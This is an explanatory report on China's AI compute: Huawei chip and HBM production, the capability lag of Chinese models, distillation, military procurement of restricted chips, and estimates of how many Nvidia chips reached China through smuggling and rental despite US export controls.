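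Huawei had planned to link 15,488 chips in its next system, but in September 2026 it announced one with 4,096. Experts saw the reduction as a sign of limited production capacity and memory, according to SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026). Linking chips can make each one more useful but doesn't increase their number. All 1.5 million Ascend chips expected in 2026 would fill only 183 systems of 8,192 chips each.

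**Using slower memory.** Epoch AI believes Huawei's 950PR uses no HBM. Its memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, against 4 for the 950DT. In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, this limits the 950PR to about 23 tokens a second for a single user, compared with about 57 for the 950DT. The 950PR is better suited to prefill, when the model reads a prompt, so Huawei can save its scarce HBM for chips that generate the answers.

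**Stacking logic.** Huawei's long-term plan, LogicFolding, is to split a circuit across two or more bonded layers of silicon. This fits more transistors into the same area and shortens some of the wires between them. Huawei reports that partly folding a 2026 phone chip raised its transistor density by 54 percent. It plans to use the method in an accelerator in 2030.

Stacking makes the yield problem worse because both dies have to work. If 70 percent of phone dies work, 49 percent of randomly paired stacks will work, before any bonding failures. For large accelerator dies with a 12 percent yield, less than 2 percent of stacks will work. Huawei could reduce the waste by testing dies before bonding them, but it would still have to remove hundreds of watts of heat from the stack, compared with perhaps 10 watts in a phone. Nvidia expects to release its Feynman chips in 2028, reportedly with stacked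 logic made on a much denser process.

### A Huawei data centre seen from above

Analysts can use satellite images to check what China has installed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has Ascend chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion. The site has 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, according to Epoch AI.

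Researchers followed the site's construction and used signs such as spinning cooling fans to determine when each building began operating. They cannot see the chips from above, so they estimated computing power from the cooling equipment, company disclosures and the efficiency of chips available at the time. They expect the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

The Horinger site has about as much computing power as the world's largest AI data centre had in August 2024, which Epoch AI put at 80,000 H100-equivalents. That suggests the site is two years behind the largest in size, though China's lag in total computing power could be smaller or larger. The size of a single site matters most for training a very large model, while a company can run finished models at many smaller sites.

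TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at another site in Inner Mongolia. These chips would also supply about 81,000 H100-equivalents and equal half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek intends to use them to run models and has no current plans to train on them.

### Evidence for a faster catch-up

Huawei's sales have grown quickly. SemiAnalysis estimates that it shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, so Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 would mean shipments tripling in two years. Huawei executive Eric Xu says Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China, but he also says Huawei can't meet Chinese demand, according to ServerNews. Chinese companies can gain most of the market just because Nvidia has lost access to it, so their market share is a poor measure of whether customers have enough chips.

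Tencent may move up to half of its planned 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and computing services, at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion), to Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report relayed by Freedom Bunker. Alibaba and ByteDance are also shifting money. But Chinese factories cannot keep up with demand, and Tencent's total spending will probably be lower in 2027 than in 2026. The expected fall suggests that Chinese chips are not yet a ready substitute for Nvidia's.

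Counting only Huawei leaves out Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit and several other designers. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 4.6 million accelerators in 2027 and 6.6 million in 2028, according to Freedom Bunker. If the average chip in 2028 were as fast as Huawei's planned Ascend 960, which is roughly equal to an H100, that year's shipments would equal about 6.7 million H100s. That is nearly seven times what Epoch AI projects for Huawei if it uses only Chinese-made HBM, but only about 7 percent of Nvidia's expected output.

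The gap between individual chips may also be narrower than the headline figures suggest. Epoch AI found in an earlier analysis that the best Chinese accelerator was about ten times slower than the best Western one in 2018, but had since narrowed the gap to three times. Its later study compared 4-bit speeds and found Nvidia's B300 almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950. With 8-bit numbers, the B300 is only about 4.5 times as fast.

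Epoch AI expects the gap to reach 17.5-fold in 2027, when Nvidia's Rubin chip would be competing with Huawei's 950. But Huawei has moved the launch of its faster 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. At the speed listed in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, the 960DT would cut the gap to about 9-fold, although an early launch isn't evidence of how many chips Huawei can make.

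Huawei is most competitive on memory bandwidth. By that measure, Epoch AI expects its output on Chinese HBM to rise from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028. Epoch AI also calculated that buyers got the same bandwidth for their money from both companies, assuming prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300:

4,000 GB/s ÷ $20,000 = 8,000 GB/s ÷ $40,000 = 0.2 GB/s per dollar

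That parity has not lasted. The memory shortage has pushed the 950DT's price above 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, according to a Reuters report relayed by Inc. Russia. At that price, the 950DT provides 0.11 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth per dollar, just over half as much as a B300 at $40,000. Chinese companies may still buy the 950DT because they can't get a B300.

CXMT has plenty of money to expand. It made a profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, Tom's Hardware reports, after a loss in the same period of 2025. Its capacity is growing, but high prices for ordinary memory give it a commercial reason to keep using wafers for that instead of HBM, and most of the HBM it makes still fails.

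### What production data would show

Outsiders disagree about whether the 950PR, which accounts for half of Huawei's 2026 accelerators, contains HBM. Epoch AI concludes from the chip's bandwidth and a purported photograph that it does not, while Tom's Hardware says a card built on the same chip has 112 gigabytes of HBM. Huawei says it designs its own HBM but does not name the manufacturer. If the 950PR contains Chinese HBM, China is making far more of it than Epoch AI believes.

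Analysts could take apart a sample of 950PRs and 950DTs to see what memory they use, and might also learn who made the memory and logic dies. They would then need shipment figures for each model to separate current Chinese production from old foreign stock. For SMIC, the useful number is how many working Ascend dies it makes each month, since total wafer capacity includes phone chips and defective dies.

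The key figure for memory is how many finished HBM stacks pass their tests. Each 950DT uses four stacks, so the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would need about 1 million. To reach even 10 percent of Nvidia's 2026 computing power with 950DTs alone, Huawei would need about 4.5 million chips and 18 million working stacks. CXMT has published quarterly accounts since listing in Shanghai in July 2026, but its prospectus does not mention an HBM project. If it began reporting HBM sales separately, investors could estimate how close China is to 18 million stacks.

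## Does a shortage of chips limit China's AI and its military use?

The leading American AI developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, yet China's best models trail theirs by only about seven months. Critics of export controls say the small lag suggests that chips matter less than US policymakers think. Supporters reply that Chinese developers stay close by learning from American models, and that the shortage hurts them in other ways, such as by limiting how many customers they can serve. Military use is a separate question, because an army may need very few chips.

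### What compute buys

A developer with more compute can train a larger model on more data. Capabilities have risen with training compute for years, but each further step takes several times as much compute as the one before.

Developers have also changed how they use compute. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. Post-training then improves it at particular tasks, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and learns from the successful ones. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute fell from 67 percent in early 2024 to a projected 7 percent in late 2026, while post-training's share rose from about 5 to 55 percent.

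Researchers also need compute to test new ideas, although the evidence for this is less direct. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled what would happen if AI multiplied the number of top researchers by 1,000. In the model, progress sped up only 25-fold because the researchers ran short of compute for experiments. That result depends on the model's assumptions, but it is consistent with OpenAI spending six times as much on compute as on staff.

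The most certain effect of having more compute is being able to serve more users, because every answer takes chip time. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to remote workers and estimates that a country with ten times the compute can employ about ten times as many. The ratio holds only if both countries run similar models equally efficiently. Serving more users spreads AI through the economy and brings in revenue, but that alone does not make the models better.

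### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to measure how many months Chinese models are behind the leading ones. Since 2023, the gap has averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. Every model at the top of the index in that period was American.

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek's V4 model about eight months behind. It used nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of them consist of unpublished tasks, which developers could not have used in training. The Commerce Department also enforces the chip controls, but CAISI's figure is close to Epoch AI's.

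Some other measures show almost no gap. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a 3 percent gap in September, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. The 3 percent figure comes from LiveBench, a test on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4.

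A 3 percent gap in test scores can represent months of progress, because the best models have little room to differ as they approach the maximum score. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 out of 100 and Anthropic's scored 83.4, so DeepSeek's missed 14 percent more points. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

A lag in months is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on how fast the leaders are improving. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) have been an average of four months and 8 index points behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Leading reasoning models had been gaining 14 points a year, a pace at which 8 points would take about seven months, so the leaders seem to have sped up. If they keep speeding up, a constant lag in months will mean a growing gap in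 ability.

Epoch AI also dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

### DeepSeek's R1 and later Chinese models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones, with a claimed training cost of only $6 million. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Many people concluded that China had caught up and that clever engineering could make up for a lack of chips.

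Supporters of controls pointed out that DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia's H800 chips, which the first US export rule had failed to block. DeepSeek's chief executive said the company had never been short of money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", in a statement quoted by the Institute for Progress. The $6 million figure for DeepSeek's costs covered a single training run. The AI Futures Project put the real cost closer to $1.6 billion, including the company's stock of chips.

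Later releases partly supported both sides. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but CAISI found it only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, was much stronger. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12.

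R1 was therefore not a one-off success that depended on chips bought before the controls tightened. But no Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index, though RAND had expected China to match American models during 2025.

### How a 16-fold gap becomes seven months

The Institute for Progress estimates that the American advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk. The estimate is based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past and on the 16-fold difference in compute between leading American and Chinese developers, which already counts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

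Sixteen is four doublings. If each doubling is worth the same amount of progress, it is worth 13 ÷ 4, or 3.25 months:

predicted lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

| American advantage in compute | Predicted lead |
|---|---|
| 32-fold | 16 months |
| 16-fold | 13 months |
| 8-fold | 10 months |
| 4-fold | 6.5 months |
| 2-fold | 3 months |

By this estimate, chip sales that doubled the compute of China's leading developers would shorten the American lead by about three months. The calculation is rough because it extends a past trend and assumes that both countries use their chips equally well.

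The actual lag is about half the predicted 13 months. The Institute for Progress attributes the difference, about 6.5 months, to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. By the formula above, quadrupling China's compute would shorten the lag by the same amount. ChinaTalk notes that evidence for the estimate is scarce, but considers it slightly low because Chinese developers also benefit in other ways from following the leaders. For example, they can buy the same training data months later at a much lower price.

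Distillation saves compute because a model in reinforcement learning may fail many times before it finds a good solution, and a developer who copies the solution gets it without running the failed attempts. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a study in which a small DeepSeek model learned from 800,000 examples written by the company's most powerful model. Its score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. The study shows that distillation works, but it does not measure how much Chinese developers have gained from American models.

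Anthropic says five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic has accused, denies that distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) explains the performance of its K3 model. CNAS (2026) points out that once one Chinese developer has copied a capability, others can distil it from that developer's model.

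The lag is also small, according to RAND, because even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their leading models. A country with much less compute can therefore still devote enough to training one important model. RAND compares such a country to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can make an excellent product but cannot make many different ones or sell them in large numbers.

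### Efficiency, concentration and electricity

Chinese developers also have efficient methods of their own. Z.ai (Zhipu) released GLM-5.4 in late November 2026 and says its new design lets the model, which has 750 billion weights, match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts do not consider distillation the only explanation for China's progress.

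ChinaTalk doubts that a shortage of chips makes developers more inventive, since those with more chips can test more ideas. American companies can also adopt methods that Chinese developers publish. Efficient methods help explain how China builds good models with few chips, but they do little to offset the American advantage unless they stay secret.

China could also put more of its chips into a single project. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that China had about 15 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, of which DeepSeek had barely 1 percentage point. If one national project received 10 percent of the world total and the leading American company had 15 to 20 percent, the American company would have only 1.5 to 2 times as many chips. That would give it a lead of two to three months by the formula above. But so far China's chips are spread among many competing companies, so concentration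 explains little of why China's lag is small today.

China's electricity supply is an even weaker explanation. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run inefficient chips in large numbers. But Qian notes that industry uses almost two thirds of China's electricity, and that extra power can't replace missing chips and memory.

### Is the shortage one of money?

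Chinese AI companies might have fewer chips than American ones even without export controls, because they earn much less. China's six leading AI companies together make about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million (CAISI 2026), enough to buy about 3,900 H200s at $27,000 each. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

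The AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025, and that export controls raised the price Chinese companies paid for compute by about 60 percent. On these estimates, American companies would be adding about 6.4 times as much compute (4 × 1.6), mostly because they spent more.

But controls can also reduce spending, because companies can't buy chips that no one is allowed to sell them. By May 2026, companies had applied to ship 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to China, which would cost $92 billion at $27,000 each. Some applicants may have asked for more than they could afford or expected to get, but the total suggests that the largest Chinese companies would buy far more chips if they could. Money is probably a tighter limit for start-ups such as Z.ai.

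Low revenue is also partly a result of the shortage, because a company without enough chips has to turn customers away or serve them more slowly. Other causes are unrelated to export controls. Bloomberg Intelligence counts more than 1,100 language models competing in China, and DeepSeek and Tencent still offer their chatbots for free.

### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after Washington imposed the first controls, so it cannot show whether they increased the lag.

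China's record also doesn't show what strict controls would do. Chinese developers bought H800s and H20s legally from Nvidia and rented more chips abroad. Huawei also obtained dies from TSMC that RAND considers equal to about 1 million H100s. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish China's homegrown capabilities from those it gets from the United States through means such as smuggled chips and distilled models. The measured lag combines the two, so it cannot show how far behind China would be with only its own resources.

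Events in late 2026 are the closest we have to a test, but two things changed at almost the same time. American companies made distillation harder, and Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Then, on 19 November, the BIS rule on rented computing took effect.

Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with the matter who partly blamed the safeguards against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. The original delay is weak evidence about the effect of a chip shortage, because Z.ai was already behind schedule when the rule arrived.

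Moonshot is more exposed because it mainly rents chips overseas. If it loses all of that capacity, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to a person who knows its operations. This is a forecast, and the operators that rent to Moonshot may still get licences. Tencent, a larger company, said in November that its model training would slow down, according to The Straits Times' *China AI performance gap with US likely to widen*.

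In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that limits on distillation mainly slow post-training, and so affect updates to existing models, while limits on compute mainly slow the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models. If updates keep appearing in 2027 but flagships fall behind schedule, the shortage of compute is a more likely cause than limits on distillation.

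Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on foreign data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its chips. If Moonshot loses ground to DeepSeek after the February licence deadline, that would be further evidence that the rule works. It would not be conclusive, because the two companies may also differ in how much they depend on distillation.

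### Nvidia chips in procurement records

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies reflects companies' ties and does not show what they do with their chips. Procurement records are more specific. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* examines contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and finds that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth $1.7 million and enough to fill seven standard servers.

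C4ADS, a non-profit research group, argues that the buyers' academic status obscures ties to military and intelligence bodies. Most of its published examples have civilian purposes and only indirect links to defence. Shanghai Maritime University, for instance, sought two A800s and ten gaming cards for the remote control of a container terminal, but had not yet awarded the contract. The university has supplied a design institute that belongs to a state-owned defence shipbuilder. These records are stronger evidence that restricted chips reach China than that its military uses them.

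The military's own documents are stronger evidence. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick draw on thousands of AI-related procurement notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published over three years, and find hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures with the help of DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Another military unit wanted to rent supercomputer time on V100s or A100s.

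In other notices, units requested commercial models. One wanted a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles, and another wanted a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions.

These requests contradict Jensen Huang's claim that the Chinese military does not need Nvidia's chips. They do not show how many chips the military received, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot judge the scale on which it uses them. Many of the notices also require Chinese technology, which fits Huang's argument that the military would rather not depend on American hardware.

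### Uses that need few chips

Limiting China's total supply of chips is a poor way to stop a laboratory that needs only 16. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is equal to 660,000 H100s, or roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million H100s. A military cluster of 10,000 H100s would take up 0.5 percent of that. If stricter controls halved the total, the same cluster would take up 1 percent, and the government could still reserve that much for the military.

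Some military systems, including some computer vision systems that identify targets in images, don't need advanced chips, according to Bresnick (2026) in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*. He argues that fusing data from many sensors, running language models and supporting commanders' decisions do need advanced compute. But many of the PLA's contracts in these areas are small and short-term, which suggests that it is still experimenting. A shortage would matter more if the PLA tried to use such systems across all its forces.

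Controls could have a larger effect by slowing the development of commercial models that the PLA adopts. If a chip shortage delays DeepSeek's next model by six months, the PLA would also get it six months later. The delay does not affect models the PLA already has, and developers cannot recall open weights after publishing them.

The PLA can also benefit from American models that run on chips outside China. *Anthropic's 154-Page Warning Is the Best Argument Yet for Beating China*, an article in the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, describes a case from a report that Anthropic published in September 2026. A user whom Anthropic linked to Chinese research institutions, including the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, used Claude to develop about 16 software modules for electronic warfare and attacks on air defences. The software's default scenario listed 12 targets in Taiwan. Chip controls cannot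 prevent this kind of use, so prevention depends on how well American companies check their customers.

Using a capable model can also be cheap. In a test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A military hacking unit could afford that under any realistic limit on China's chips. Chip controls can give defenders more time to prepare by delaying the arrival of a model capable of such attacks, but they do little to prevent the attacks once the model is available.

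## How chips and computing time reach China despite the controls

Chinese organisations get American computing power by buying the chips that the US allows, smuggling in others, and renting chips that stay in other countries. Smuggling breaks US law, but most companies considered renting legal until the November 2026 rule on remote access. By ChinaTalk's count, smuggled chips supply only about a quarter of the foreign computing power available to China, so even perfect policing of shipments would have left most of it in place.

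### What China bought legally

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China had legally bought foreign chips equal to about 460,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000. ChinaTalk trusts this figure more than its others because Nvidia and AMD, as public companies, report their sales.

| Chip | Units bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (before October 2022) | 198,000 | 62,000 |
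| A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,500 |

About 86 percent of this computing power came from chips that Nvidia and AMD had designed to fit within the limits, so that share reflects where BIS set the limits rather than how well it enforced them. The total excludes the licensed H200s that Nvidia delivered in the second half of 2026, which probably add fewer than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

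### What prosecutors allege

US court papers tend to describe the same pattern. A company orders servers and says they are for a user in a country where the sale is allowed, and intermediaries then send them on to China. Headline sums are hard to compare because some cover completed shipments and others cover orders or purchases.

| Case | Sum | What the sum covers | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
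| Operation Gatekeeper (Texas) | At least $160 million | Exports and attempted exports, October 2024 to May 2025 | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two other men face charges |
| Supermicro servers (New York) | About $2.5 billion | One Southeast Asian company's purchases in 2024 and 2025 | One defendant pleaded guilty, one pleaded not guilty and one is a fugitive |
| Earthmade Computer (California) | More than $300 million | Servers allegedly smuggled in 2023 and 2024 | The owner faces three charges |
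| Order for a Thai company (California) | About $170 million | An order that the seller never completed | Three men face charges |

In Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling H100s and H200s. The Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* describes false shipping papers and more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that prosecutors estimated about $50 million worth of chips reached China, much less than the $160 million worth involved in the case.

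The Supermicro case is more than eight times as large as any other in the table. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the server maker, along with a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor. They allege the three conspired to divert servers to China through the Southeast Asian buyer. The indictment values the servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone at about $510 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

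Prosecutors base the wider allegation partly on the buyer's size. According to the indictment, quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the company had no capacity "to store or use the massive quantities of servers" it was buying, and most of them went to China. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, a reasonable figure for H200s but low for B200s, the chips would need about 100 megawatts, well over half of what the computing equipment at Huawei's Horinger site uses.

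The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the indictment accuses him of helping to stage dummy servers and lying to a Commerce Department officer inspecting them. Liaw denies the charges, and the court set his trial for 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Supermicro is not a defendant. It dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two men.

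The $300 million case became public on 1 October 2026, when federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes an FBI official's allegation that Lui sold to the Chinese government. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that the indictment cites a $7.6 million order for 27 H100 servers, which Lui allegedly shipped to Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors say a co-conspirator later emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China.

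That order works out at about $281,000 per server. At that price, the full $300 million would have bought Lui about 1,070 servers containing roughly 8,500 H100s, although the charges also cover older A100s.

Prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over illegal exports of Nvidia's B300 chip to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. The B300 is newer than any chip listed in the Supermicro indictment.

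Sellers' checks sometimes work. In October 2023, a man ordered 750 servers on behalf of a company in Thailand and paid more than $20 million towards them, according to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* (2026). The chip manufacturer could not confirm that the Thai user was genuine, and the sale fell through. US authorities charged the man and two others in March 2026.

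The penalties can be small compared with the profits. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports a sentence of one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) estimates that smugglers made about $140 million from three deals described in the press, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

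### Counting the chips nobody caught

Court cases and press investigations cover only detected smuggling. Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways, by counting smuggled chips when they leave the legitimate supply chain and by counting them when dealers sell them in China. Nearly every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so the two counts should roughly agree.

The count of diverted chips follows this logic:

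smuggled compute ≈ alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that came to light

Epoch AI began with 12 cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them make up 89 percent of that total: the Supermicro servers, at 141,000, and the chips that reporters could not account for at the cloud company Megaspeed, at 111,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

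Epoch AI then allows for false or exaggerated allegations by assuming that reports are about 80 percent accurate overall and adjusting individual cases. For Supermicro, it assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China.

Finally, Epoch AI divides by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has become public. Nobody has measured this rate, so Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, although one of its footnotes gives the top as 60. It based the median partly on detection rates found in research on other crimes, about 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate for chip smuggling than for drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover that person's earlier shipments.

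This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Multiplying 530,000 by the 25 percent detection rate gives about 130,000, so the model in effect assumes that a little under half of the alleged chips reached China.

The same allegations lead to very different totals depending on the detection rate:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total if all 300,000 alleged H100-equivalents reached China | Total if 130,000 did |
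|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 375,000 | 160,000 |
| 60 percent | 500,000 | 220,000 |
| 25 percent | 1.2 million | 520,000 |
| 10 percent | 3 million | 1.3 million |

Lowering the detection rate from 80 to 10 percent multiplies the result by eight. The 3 million in the bottom row is more than ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing power, so a 10 percent detection rate is plausible only if many of the allegations are wrong or many of the chips never arrived.

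Smuggling can come to light long after it happens. The shipments alleged in the Lui case date from 2023 and 2024, but the charges did not become public until five months after Epoch AI published its estimate. The case would add only about 3 percent to the alleged total, even if all the money had been spent on H100 servers.

### Counting from the dealers' side

Selling restricted American chips is not illegal in China, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. In mid-2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors online and the *New York Times* found nearly 100. Some sold a few dozen chips a month, and one described an order for 2,000.

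Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the chips each one sells in a year. It then allows for chips that users arrange to import without a dealer, which it puts at about 18 percent. Its ranges for 2024 run from 38 to 150 dealers and from about 200 to 12,000 chips each. With 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each, for example, the calculation would be:

75 × 1,600 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips

Epoch AI assumes that sales vary widely between dealers, so a few very large dealers can raise the total considerably. It also allows for larger volumes between April and July 2025, when the US had blocked H20 sales to China. The *Financial Times* reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips in that period. Epoch AI's estimate based on the number of dealers has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

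The final estimate, a weighted average of the two counts, is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion count, but the final median is closer to the dealers' figure because some very high values in both distributions pull the average up.

The two counts share some evidence. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the evidence on dealers, and some servers the *Financial Times* found on sale may have come from the Supermicro scheme. Both counts also rely heavily on what journalists uncovered, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent measurements would be.

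### How other estimates compare

CNAS produced an earlier estimate for 2024, and ChinaTalk extended it to 2025. Epoch AI converted the results into comparable units:

| Period | Source | Chips smuggled | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | ChinaTalk | 378,000 | 452,000 |
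| Both years | Epoch AI | 466,000 | 663,000 |

Over the two years combined, Epoch AI estimates that 23 percent more chips were smuggled than ChinaTalk does, but 47 percent more computing power. Much of the difference therefore comes from their assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. The *Financial Times* reported that the B200 was the most widely available chip on the Chinese black market, which supports Epoch AI's assumption.

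CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable, since dealers can advertise chips they don't have.

A single case can change such estimates considerably. ChinaTalk first estimated that 240,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025, then raised the figure by 30 percent after the Supermicro charges. The estimates are also not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch AI based its dealer count on CNAS's method.

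### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Chinese and Malaysian trade records provide evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on accounts from dealers or prosecutors. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion in server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips.

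Two countries' records of the same trade often disagree for innocent reasons. The countries may classify goods differently, or one may leave out goods that only pass through a free trade zone. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. But the direction of the gap is consistent with smuggling, because an exporter who needs a permit has a reason to hide what is in a shipment, while a Chinese importer has less to fear from declaring it.

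Malaysian customs intercepted one such shipment of 30 servers, worth about $12.2 million, at Kuala Lumpur's airport on 15 October 2026, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). The papers falsely described the servers as electric components, so they would not have appeared in Malaysia's records as servers. Officials suspect that the same syndicate was behind a shipment of 72 servers that customs seized in June.

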